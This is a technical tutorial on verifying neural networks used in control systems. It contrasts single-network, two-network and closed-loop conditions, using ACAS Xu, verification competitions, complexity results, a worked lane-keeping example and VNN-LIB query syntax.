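# Verifying neural networks in cyber-physical systems: conditions on one network, on two networks, and on the closed loop

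## A neural network in a control loop, and what it means to verify it

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls a physical process. Examples include cruise control in a car, an autopilot, and an insulin pump. In some of these systems, part of the software is a neural network, a function whose numerical parameters are learned from examples. A trained network usually behaves well on those examples and on similar inputs, but training guarantees nothing about other inputs, and small changes to an input sometimes change the output drastically. In neural network verification, an engineer states the desired guarantee mathematically, and an algorithm tries to prove it for every input or starting state in a given set, usually an infinite one. The guarantee can concern one network, the agreement between two networks, or the motion of the machine that a network controls.

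### What the network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, always in one direction. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms several weighted sums, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every result. In the notation of Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, layer l computes

z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾, and then x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(z⁽ˡ⁾),

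where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b the constants. The last layer stops at the weighted sums, so the outputs can be negative. Training chooses W and b. After that they stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary function N from input vectors to output vectors.

The most common choice of σ in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced the influential early algorithm *Reluplex*, call a ReLU active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and the output is 0. Fixing which ReLUs are active makes the network a single linear function, so the full network is piecewise linear. Verification is difficult because n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, and each can give a different linear piece. Katz and colleagues proved that checking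 even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

### The plant and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state is a list of quantities such as positions and speeds, and an equation describes how the state x changes under a control input u:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)).

The controller reads the state and computes the input u. This input changes the state, which the controller then reads again. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. Everett points out that the network's outputs influence its own later inputs, so any slack in a proof's bound on the outputs compounds over time.

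A digital controller samples the state at fixed intervals, evaluates the network once per sample, and holds the output constant until the next sample. This is called sample-and-hold control. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a verification tool of the same name, analyses a cruise controller that works this way. Every 0.1 seconds, a small network sets the car's acceleration using radar measurements of the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. A five-second braking scenario therefore contains fifty evaluations of the network, and between evaluations the car follows a command based on measurements up to 0.1 seconds old.

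The same example shows why the plant matters as much as the network. Using a linear model of the two cars, Tran and colleagues proved that the following car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes from a speed between 29 and 30 metres per second. They then added a small friction term to the model without changing the network, which had been trained using the linear model. To their surprise, the system was now unsafe in every case they examined.

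### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft that it is clear of conflict or that it should make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first computed the advice as a table of scores that took hundreds of gigabytes. Even after heavy thinning, the table took more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. One large network matched the table well but took fifty times as long to evaluate, so they used 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost and five previous advisories. Each small network takes the five remaining quantities (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles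 and two speeds) and returns a score for each advisory. In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, every network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, the system gives the advisory with the lowest score, and all the networks together take less than 3 MB. These networks are an early prototype and come with ten standard properties. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still calls them the most widely used reference implementation in the literature. ACAS Xu is also a closed loop, since each advisory helps select the network that runs next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses this closed loop and finds the prototype's neural network compression unsafe.

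### An example small enough to compute by hand

Nobody can follow 300 ReLUs on paper. The following plant has a single state variable and moves in discrete steps:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

Here x is the state at one sample, u is the network's output and x⁺ is the state at the next sample. x can be read as a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative on the left. Without control (u = 0), the vehicle drifts away from the centre, and its distance grows by a fifth at every step. It starts with |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe.

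The controller N has one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output:

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For positive x only ReLU(x) is active, and for negative x only ReLU(−x) is active. The output is −x in both cases, so N(x) = −x everywhere. (Katz and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with the mirror image of this network, whose output equals its input.) Although this function is simple, a checking algorithm receives only the weights, so it has to handle these two ReLUs just as it would two ReLUs in a larger network.

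Two candidate replacements for N keep its hidden layer and change only the size of the output weights. We can think of them as compressed versions of N, one slightly inaccurate and the other very inaccurate.

| Network | Size of output weights | Formula | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, the original controller | 1 | −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | −x |
| M, a replacement | 0.9 | −0.9 ReLU(x) + 0.9 ReLU(−x) | −0.9x |
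| P, a replacement | 0.1 | −0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.1 ReLU(−x) | −0.1x |

### Three kinds of condition

A verification condition is a precise mathematical statement that must hold for every input or starting state in a given set. A single-network condition has the form

for all x ∈ X: N(x) ∈ Y,

where X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For an ACAS Xu network, X might contain the encounters with an intruder close ahead, and Y the score lists in which "clear of conflict" does not win.

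A two-network condition relates two outputs:

for all x ∈ X: (N(x), M(x)) ∈ R.

The relation R often requires the two outputs to be close, meaning |N(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε for some tolerance ε. R can also compare one network's outputs on two slightly different inputs. Katz and colleagues place two copies of a network side by side to express the requirement that nearby inputs always give nearby outputs.

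A closed-loop condition concerns the plant:

for all x₀ ∈ X₀ and all t from 0 to T: x(t) ∉ U.

Here X₀ is the set of starting states, U is the unsafe set, and x(t) is the trajectory, the path of states that the plant follows from x₀ under the network's control. The horizon T can be finite or unlimited. In the lane example, the condition is that from every start with |x₀| ≤ 1, the state satisfies |x| < 1.5 at every later step. The network affects the condition only through x(t). Some closed-loop conditions also require the plant to reach a goal set in time.

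Two papers each drew one of these distinctions. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, an early survey, separated properties of one network from equivalence between two. Their "invariance" is the single-network condition above, in which a precondition on the input implies a postcondition on the output. Their "equivalence" requires two networks to give equal outputs, or outputs within a tolerance. They also list a second single-network property, invertibility, which in practice means finding an input that produces a given output. They found only one earlier contribution on equivalence, and it dealt with binarized networks, whose weights take two values. Their classification does not include closed loops. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, distinguished work on the learned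 component alone from work on the whole system. They note that specifications for a network usually constrain its outputs, whereas specifications for a control loop constrain the states of the plant.

### Why tests do not add up to a proof

A counterexample is a concrete input or starting state that violates the condition. One is enough to refute it. No finite number of successful tests can establish it, and a small construction shows why. Take a ReLU network with one input that has passed a million tests, and add to its output the term

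K · [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d)].

This term is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2d, where it forms a spike of height K·d. We can choose a and d so that the spike falls between two neighbouring test points. The new network then passes the same million tests, but we can make its error between those points as large as we like by increasing K.

Five 32-bit inputs allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 10⁴⁸, which is finite but far too many to test exhaustively. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to rule out faults in the networks.

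Simulation works well for estimating how often things go wrong in realistic traffic. From 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with their final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. These estimates help in choosing between the two designs, but they are averages and don't rule out a disastrous advisory in some untested encounter, as Julian and colleagues acknowledge.

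### Sound, complete, and the price of speed

A checker is sound if it never reports "verified" when the condition is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the condition holds. A "verified" result can be relied on only if the checker is sound. Completeness is useful but not essential, and it often takes a lot of computation.

Many checkers compute an over-approximation instead of the exact set of possible values. An over-approximation contains every possible value and usually some impossible ones too. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], because it does not track that both terms are the same number. If the over-approximation lies entirely inside the acceptable set, the condition holds. If part of it lies outside, the values there may be impossible ones, so the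 check does not settle whether the condition holds.

For this reason, Tran and colleagues built NNV to return "safe" or "unknown" in its over-approximate mode. If the analysis is inconclusive, the tool runs simulations to look for a real counterexample. Its exact mode, which is sound and complete, returns "safe" or "unsafe" but can be much slower. On one ACAS Xu property that 42 of the 45 networks satisfy, the exact method settled all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds. A coarse over-approximation took 3 seconds and proved the property for two networks, while a tighter one took 52 seconds and proved it for 29.

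### Two yearly competitions

Researchers compare their tools at two annual events, one for networks alone and one for closed loops. The event for networks, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), has run since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. The condition file describes a counterexample, so a tool proves the condition by showing that no input fits the description. A correct answer earns 10 points whether the condition holds or fails, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems.

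ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems, covers closed-loop verification. Its category for Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems, AINNCS, had its eighth edition in 2026, with four tools and twelve benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the category as complementary to VNN-COMP and decline to rank the tools. The benchmarks include the cruise controller, a simple car that must reach a target region within ten seconds, and a system related to ACAS Xu that uses vertical manoeuvres. The tools do not always analyse the same loop, because immrax supports only continuous feedback and therefore omits the sample-and-hold.

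The division of labour has recently become less neat. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the text format in which VNN-COMP states its conditions, appeared in 2026 and lets one condition mention several networks. Ladner and colleagues list two ACAS Xu benchmarks, isomorphic_acasxu and monotonic_acasxu, that exist only in that version. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, includes the plant. Its proposers merged the system's dynamics, safety constraints and control policy into one large network, so that an ordinary network checker can determine whether the closed loop always stays within a given set of states once it enters.

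## Choosing which of the three conditions to prove

The requirement that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other is a closed-loop condition, because the distance between them is part of the plant's state. No ACAS Xu network outputs this distance, and an advisory affects it only through the turn that follows. Most requirements on a position, a speed or a patient's blood sugar over time are also closed-loop conditions. "Never advise a strong turn when the intruder is far away" limits one output for certain inputs, so a single-network condition fully expresses it. "The compressed network gives the same advice as the original" relates the outputs of two networks, so it needs a two-network condition.

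An engineer can usually tell from the requirement which condition to prove, but may be tempted to prove an easier one. Bak and Tran observe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most verification work on the ACAS Xu networks has dealt with properties of the networks alone, although the system is meant to avoid collisions.

### What each proof needs and what it leaves open

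To prove a single-network condition, the engineer needs the network, an input region and a set of acceptable outputs. The choice of region matters because the proof covers only inputs inside it. The guarantee applies to each evaluation of the network separately, so it does not establish how the plant responds to an output or which input the network receives next.

A two-network condition also needs a tolerance and a reference network that there is already reason to trust. The proof shows that the new network stays close to the reference, even where the reference is wrong. Two copies of the bad controller P from the lane example always give identical outputs, yet both let the vehicle leave its lane. Closeness supports a safety claim only if the closed loop with the reference network has enough safety margin to stay safe despite the difference between the two networks.

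A closed-loop condition requires the most information. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the problem by the starting states, the plant's equations, how the network's output enters them, the possible disturbances, the time step, the horizon, the goal set and the unsafe states at each step. The proof covers the modelled plant up to the horizon.

The VerticalCAS benchmark shows how much a safety result can depend on these entries. Its system, which is related to ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. Most advisories allow several accelerations, and the pilot may choose among them. Sasaki and colleagues report results from the tool CORA for the same networks at four initial rates of descent. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the system is safe at 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and unsafe at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer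 together, the system is safe only at 19.5.

### A bounded output does not keep the vehicle in its lane

Suppose an engineer proves that |P(x)| ≤ 1 for every x with |x| ≤ 1. The condition holds with plenty to spare, since P(x) = −0.1x never exceeds 0.1 in size there. With P in the loop, however, the vehicle follows

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.1x = 1.1x.

From x = 1 it moves to 1.1, 1.21, 1.331, 1.464 and then 1.611 metres, so it enters the unsafe set at the fifth step.

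The original controller N satisfies the same condition, |N(x)| ≤ 1, and its loop is x⁺ = 0.2x, which brings the vehicle back towards the centre. Since both controllers satisfy the condition but only one is safe, no checker can prove safety from it. Checking a larger input region would not help, because |P(x)| ≤ 1 holds for all |x| ≤ 10. The condition omits the plant's factor of 1.2. An engineer who knows this factor can write a stricter network condition that implies safety, for example by requiring a large enough correction at each distance from the centre.

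The result also depends on the horizon. The closed-loop condition holds even for P over four steps, but over five it fails, though only for starts more than about 0.93 metres from the centre. A five-step test from a random start would therefore miss the problem about 93% of the time.

### The ACAS Xu prototype in closed loop

One of the standard ACAS Xu properties requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It covers a single evaluation of a network, but not how the aircraft responds to the turn command or whether a later advisory reverses the turn. Bak and Tran tried to prove the requirement that matters, which is that no near mid-air collisions occur over the whole operating range.

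The analysis makes favourable assumptions. Sensors are perfect, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak advisory and 3 for a strong one. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet when no vertical separation remains. The analysis checks this once per second, whenever a network runs. Real pilots react late and real sensors are noisy, so a safety proof under these assumptions would have been a bare minimum, and a collision under them is hard to dismiss.

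Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions. To make the search manageable, they altered the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to a network, a step they call state quantization. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory (for a given previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation), and one run of the network reveals it. The method never has to reason about individual ReLUs. It works as follows:

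1. Divide the collision states into small pieces. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 position squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 possible last advisories and 2 cases of vertical motion. Multiplied together, these give 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, compute the states one second earlier from which the last advisory leads into it. The model is linear between advisories, so this step is exact.
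3. Run the networks on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier states, and keep only the cells where a network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to this piece. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found the start of a collision.

They then reran the original system from each such starting state, without rounding. If the run was harmless, they made the grid finer and searched again.

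The attempted proof failed. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters also produced collisions. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow, and the two come within 309 feet of each other. In another, the ownship has already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind, but the system steers it back into that path, causing a near collision.

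Many of the unsafe encounters paired a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed restricted to 1,000–1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. It applies only to the system with rounding, not to the original. They found another collision in the original system with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

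Random simulation makes the networks look much safer. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in an earlier evaluation of the networks' collision risk. A batch contained an average of 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when their vertical separation shrank during the encounter, so most batches of the second kind contained none.

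The analysis covers the networks but not the table they compress, so it does not show that compression caused the collisions. In the encounter with the slow ownship, the networks commanded a turn at the first opportunity, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range. A network that reproduced the table perfectly might have failed there too. If so, proving that the network matched the table would not have prevented the collision.

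### When a single-network condition is the right one

Suppose the lane vehicle's steering motor burns out when a command exceeds 1 in size. Then |P(x)| ≤ 1 over all possible inputs is the requirement itself, and a closed-loop proof would add only cost. The single-network proof also survives changes to the plant. When Tran and colleagues added friction to their cruise-control model, the loop went from safe to unsafe, but a bound on the network's output would still have held for every input in its region. (If the engineer can simply clip the output, the clipping enforces the limit without a proof. A proof can then show that the clipping never interferes.)

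A single-network condition may also be the only option when nobody has a usable model of what produces the inputs. A network that finds a runway in camera images receives pixels, and it is very hard to write an equation that predicts those pixels from the aircraft's position. Everett lists realistic perception from cameras and lidar among the open issues in verifying closed loops. An engineer can still prove that small changes to a given image do not change the network's answer, but that does not prove any requirement on the aircraft's path.

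### What each level costs in theory

A first way to compare the three conditions is by computational complexity. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a linear condition is NP-complete. Proving that it has no violation is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

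Katz and colleagues gave the original proof, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The original certificate was a violating input, but the proof didn't limit how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active as the certificate. Once the list is fixed, the problem is linear, and linear programming solves it in polynomial time. The problem is therefore also solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. Without such a bound, it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that simplifying the input region does not remove this hardness, which remains for every flat-sided region with non-zero volume, even if the condition is just an upper limit on one output.

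Comparing two networks is in the same complexity class. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete by converting single-network problems into equivalence problems. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that finding violations of top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to rank the same output first, is NP-complete. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), exact equality is decidable in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but coNP-complete for any fixed number of layers from two upwards. The polynomial-time result is of little use for compressed networks, which are rarely exact copies of the original. Even N and M, which share a hidden layer, differ everywhere except at 0.

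A closed loop with a fixed number of steps stays in this class if the plant is piecewise linear, because chaining the network and plant together once per step gives another piecewise-linear function. But the chain gets large. The cruise controller in ARCH-COMP has five layers of 20 neurons, so chaining the fifty evaluations in its braking scenario gives 5,000 neurons. Many plants also have equations that are not piecewise linear, and these need separate treatment.

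No algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it reaches a target state, even with unlimited time. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, using a plant that only turns the network's output into the next state. The network has three inputs, which hold the current line number of a small program and the values of two counters. Each pass through its six hidden layers executes one instruction, which adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The loop reaches its target state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind halts. The result holds even for a single starting state and whole-number weights.

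For plants that switch between linear modes, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that finds a violation whenever one exists, by checking zero steps, then one, then two, and so on. If the loop is safe, it never stops. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a loop is stable, meaning that it settles at its resting point, is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron.

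Some controllers use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), instead of ReLU. The exponential makes it unclear whether an algorithm can always decide even a single-network condition. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proves that an algorithm can do so for networks with one hidden layer, if the inputs lie in intervals and certain exponentials of the biases and interval limits are rational. This requirement is restrictive because e raised to any non-zero rational power is irrational, and computers store biases as rational numbers. For deeper networks, the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. In general, the paper shows that the problem is δ-decidable, meaning that it becomes decidable once every constraint is loosened by a small amount δ. All three results concern the network alone, although the Verisig tool also checks closed loops.

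### What the theory means in practice

These theorems rule out a checker that settles every loop for all time, but they don't determine how long a particular problem will take. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP results from Sasaki and colleagues, CORA proved or refuted 21 of 23 closed-loop instances, each in less than seven minutes. One of the proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers a box of starting states with 40% of the intended width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the intended volume. How a network was trained can affect the running time more than its size does. CORA needed 412 seconds for one navigation controller and 2.3 seconds for another with the same layers and task, which its designers had trained on sets of states instead of single points.

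Individual loops can also be easy to verify, even though the general problem is undecidable. With controller N, the vehicle follows x⁺ = 0.2x, so if it starts within 1 metre of the centre, it stays within 1 metre forever.

Whichever condition is to be proved, it makes sense to look for a counterexample first. For most benchmarks, CORA starts with random simulations and attempts a proof only if none violates the condition.

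| Requirement | Condition to prove | Needed first | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output stays within a limit | Single-network | A region containing every input that can occur | What the plant does |
| A new network behaves like the old one | Two-network | A trusted reference, an input region and a tolerance | Whether the reference is safe |
| The plant stays safe for a set time | Closed-loop, fixed horizon | A plant model, starting states and timing | Later times and errors in the model |
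| The plant stays safe forever | Closed-loop, no horizon | The same, and usually an invariant | Errors in the model |
| The plant stays safe, but nobody can model it | Single-network, as partial evidence | An input region and a useful output constraint | The requirement itself |

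## Writing a condition for one network

To have a single-network condition checked, an engineer turns it into a question about a possible counterexample. This takes four steps:

1. Fix the input region X, usually by giving each input a lower and an upper limit.
2. Fix the output constraint that must hold for every input in X.
3. Negate the output constraint, but leave the region as it is.
4. Ask the checker whether any input in X satisfies the negated constraint.

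For the lane vehicle, a useful condition is

for all x with |x| ≤ 1: |N(x) + x| ≤ 0.6.

This means the steering command must stay within 0.6 of −x. The unsafe controller P satisfied the earlier limit of 1 on the size of the command but fails this condition, because P(x) + x = 0.9x reaches 0.9 at x = 1. N and M both pass, since N(x) + x = 0 and M(x) + x = 0.1x. The condition also implies safety, because the next position, 1.2x + N(x) = 0.2x + (N(x) + x), is at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 metres from the centre.

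The checker then determines whether there is an x between −1 and 1 for which N(x) + x is above 0.6 or below −0.6.

### Why the checker gets the negation

The checker searches for a counterexample, so the query is the negation of the condition. If the query is satisfiable, a counterexample exists and the condition is false; if it is unsatisfiable, the condition holds. Negation turns ≤ into >. It also turns "and" into "or", because N(x) + x has to respect both limits and a counterexample only needs to break one.

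"Satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" are easy to confuse because "satisfiable" is the bad outcome. In their ACAS Xu results, Tran and colleagues define SAT as safe and UNSAT as unsafe, but in their table they count the 42 networks that satisfy the property as UNSAT. A reader who relied on the definition would conclude that 42 of the 45 networks are unsafe, when only three are.

A counterexample must also lie inside the region. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues removed it for inputs in 2026 because widening the region even slightly can make an unsatisfiable query satisfiable. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be marked correct.

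### Four forms used in control

The simplest form is an output limit:

for all x ∈ X: l ≤ N(x) ≤ u.

For an insulin pump, l would be 0 and u the largest dose that is safe to give at once.

Other networks return a score for each possible action, and only the ranking of the scores determines what the system does. In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins. If sᵢ(x) is the score of advisory i, the two basic ranking conditions are:

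- never advise i: for all x ∈ X, some other advisory j has sⱼ(x) < sᵢ(x)
- always advise i: for all x ∈ X, every other advisory j has sⱼ(x) > sᵢ(x)

With five advisories, a counterexample to "never advise i" must satisfy four inequalities at once, since sᵢ must be no higher than each of the other four scores, whereas a counterexample to "always advise i" needs only one other score no higher than sᵢ.

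A third form ties the output to the input that produced it, as in the lane condition. In general it reads

for all x ∈ X: g(x, N(x)) ≤ 0,

where g is a function that the engineer chooses. Cruise control offers another example. Tran and colleagues define the safe gap in metres as 10 + 1.4v, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. Suppose the network receives the gap d and the speed v, and its output is an acceleration. An engineer could require braking in proportion to the missing distance:

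for all (d, v) with d ≤ 10 + 1.4v: N(d, v) ≤ −k(10 + 1.4v − d),

with a chosen constant k > 0. If a checker accepts only output limits, the engineer can build the input into the network. The lane controllers already compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Adding 1 to the first output weight and subtracting 1 from the second gives a network that outputs N(x) + x, and the condition becomes a limit of 0.6 on that output.

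Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input x̂. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at x̂ if

for all x with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ δ: the network gives the same advisory at x as at x̂.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single input. For a numerical output, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the change in the output, ‖N(x) − N(x̂)‖ ≤ ε. An engineer might require that a 5-centimetre error in the measured lane position changes the steering command by at most 0.1. Since x̂ is fixed, N(x̂) is a known number and the condition involves only one unknown run of the network. Letting both inputs vary gives global robustness, which is a two-network condition.

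Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five points for one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the advisory was constant for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. At another, it was constant for δ = 0.1, but proving this took 14,560 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for δ = 0.01. Robustness does not imply that the advice is right, since a network that always outputs "strong left" is robust everywhere.

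### Three ACAS Xu properties in full

Katz and colleagues define ten properties, φ1 to φ10. Of the three below, one limits a score, one forbids an advisory, and one allows only two advisories. Angles are in radians, measured anticlockwise from the ownship's heading, so negative angles are to its right.

| | φ1 | φ3 | φ8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (ft) | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
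| Direction to the intruder | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −π to −0.75π |
| Intruder's relative heading | any | at least 3.10 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | at most 60 | at least 960 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Networks | all 45 | 42 of the 45 | one (last advisory weak left, 100 s until vertical separation is lost) |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "clear of conflict" is not lowest | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" is lowest |

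φ1 describes a fast ownship and an almost stationary intruder more than ten miles away. It limits the score of "clear of conflict" but does not require that advisory to win. Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four.

φ3 describes a head-on encounter at very close range. The aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. The property therefore rules out an absurd advisory at the last moment, but satisfying it does little to prevent the collision.

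The three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of φ3 apply when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. The aircraft will then pass at different altitudes, so "clear of conflict" is a sensible answer. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for MATLAB, follows the competition in checking φ3 on all 45 networks and reports violations for only these three. The violations occur because the example checks φ3 on networks that its designers did not mean it to cover.

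In φ8 the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, flying in almost the same direction. The system has just advised a weak left turn and must either continue the turn or end it. A counterexample is an input for which one of the other three advisories scores lower than both permitted ones. Katz and colleagues found such an input, where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

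Sometimes a network violates a condition because the condition is flawed. φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. 35 of 36 networks violated it, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their last advisory.

### The lane condition in VNN-LIB

In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the lane query looks like this, apart from an opening line that gives the version number:

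```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (> (+ Y[0] X[0]) 0.6)
            (< (+ Y[0] X[0]) -0.6)))
```

The declaration gives the name, type and size of the input and output. The first two assertions define the region, and the last one is the negated output constraint. A counterexample must satisfy all three. The engineer passes the checker the query and a separate file that contains the weights in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. To check P instead, the engineer supplies P's file with the same query.

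Version 1.0 had only assertions. By convention, its input variables were named X0, X1 and so on, and its output variables Y0, Y1 and so on. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four defects in version 1.0. It had no formal syntax, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It had no way to state which kind of numbers a checker should use. It also had no formal semantics, meaning an exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a checker interpreted queries correctly. Ladner and colleagues say version 1.0 also lacked linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic operations as the same in versions 1.0 and 2.0.

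Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version with a formal grammar and semantics. For a single network, it brings three further improvements:

- Every input and output has a numeric type, such as `float32`. The type `real` in the lane query permits the checker to calculate with real numbers, although the deployed network uses floating point.
- A network can have several inputs and outputs, for example a camera image alongside a list of sensor readings.
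- A query can constrain hidden layers. For the lane controller, an engineer could ask whether both ReLUs are ever active at once, and the answer would be "unsatisfiable".

Checkers match inputs and outputs to the ONNX file by their order, but they find hidden layers by name. Exporting the network again can change those names and break a query that uses them.

All benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a 2.0 version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these 2.0 versions and used version 1.0 for the rest.

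### Mistakes in the condition

A parser can use a formal grammar to catch a missing bracket, but a well-formed query can still state the wrong condition. If the mistake makes the input region too large, the checker may return a counterexample that looks odd when the engineer inspects it. A region that is too small is harder to notice, because the checker may report a proof and the engineer then has no reason to look again.

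The extreme case is an empty region. If someone swaps the signs and writes x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, no input qualifies, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network, including P. An easy test is to delete the output assertion and rerun the query, which should be satisfiable if the region contains any input.

A region may also consist entirely of inputs that never occur in operation, in which case a proof over it is correct but useless. To detect this, the engineer can record the network's inputs during closed-loop simulations and check whether any fall inside the region. A partly unreachable region does less harm. For example, φ6 covers distances up to 62,000 feet, although the system's range ends at 60,760. A proof of φ6 covers more than it needs to, but a counterexample at 61,500 feet would have been irrelevant to the system's operation.

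Networks often take rescaled inputs, and a mistake in converting units can make the checked region too large or too small. Suppose a retrained lane controller receives X = x/10, where x is in metres. The region |x| ≤ 1 then becomes |X| ≤ 0.1, and the output constraint must use 10X in place of x. If the engineer forgets to convert the region, it extends 10 metres to each side, and a counterexample may show a vehicle far outside its lane. If the engineer converts the region for a network that takes metres, it shrinks to 10 centimetres on each side. In that smaller region, |P(x) + x| is at most 0.09, so the checker reports the unsafe controller P as verified. Evaluating the network at a few inputs with known outputs exposes both errors.

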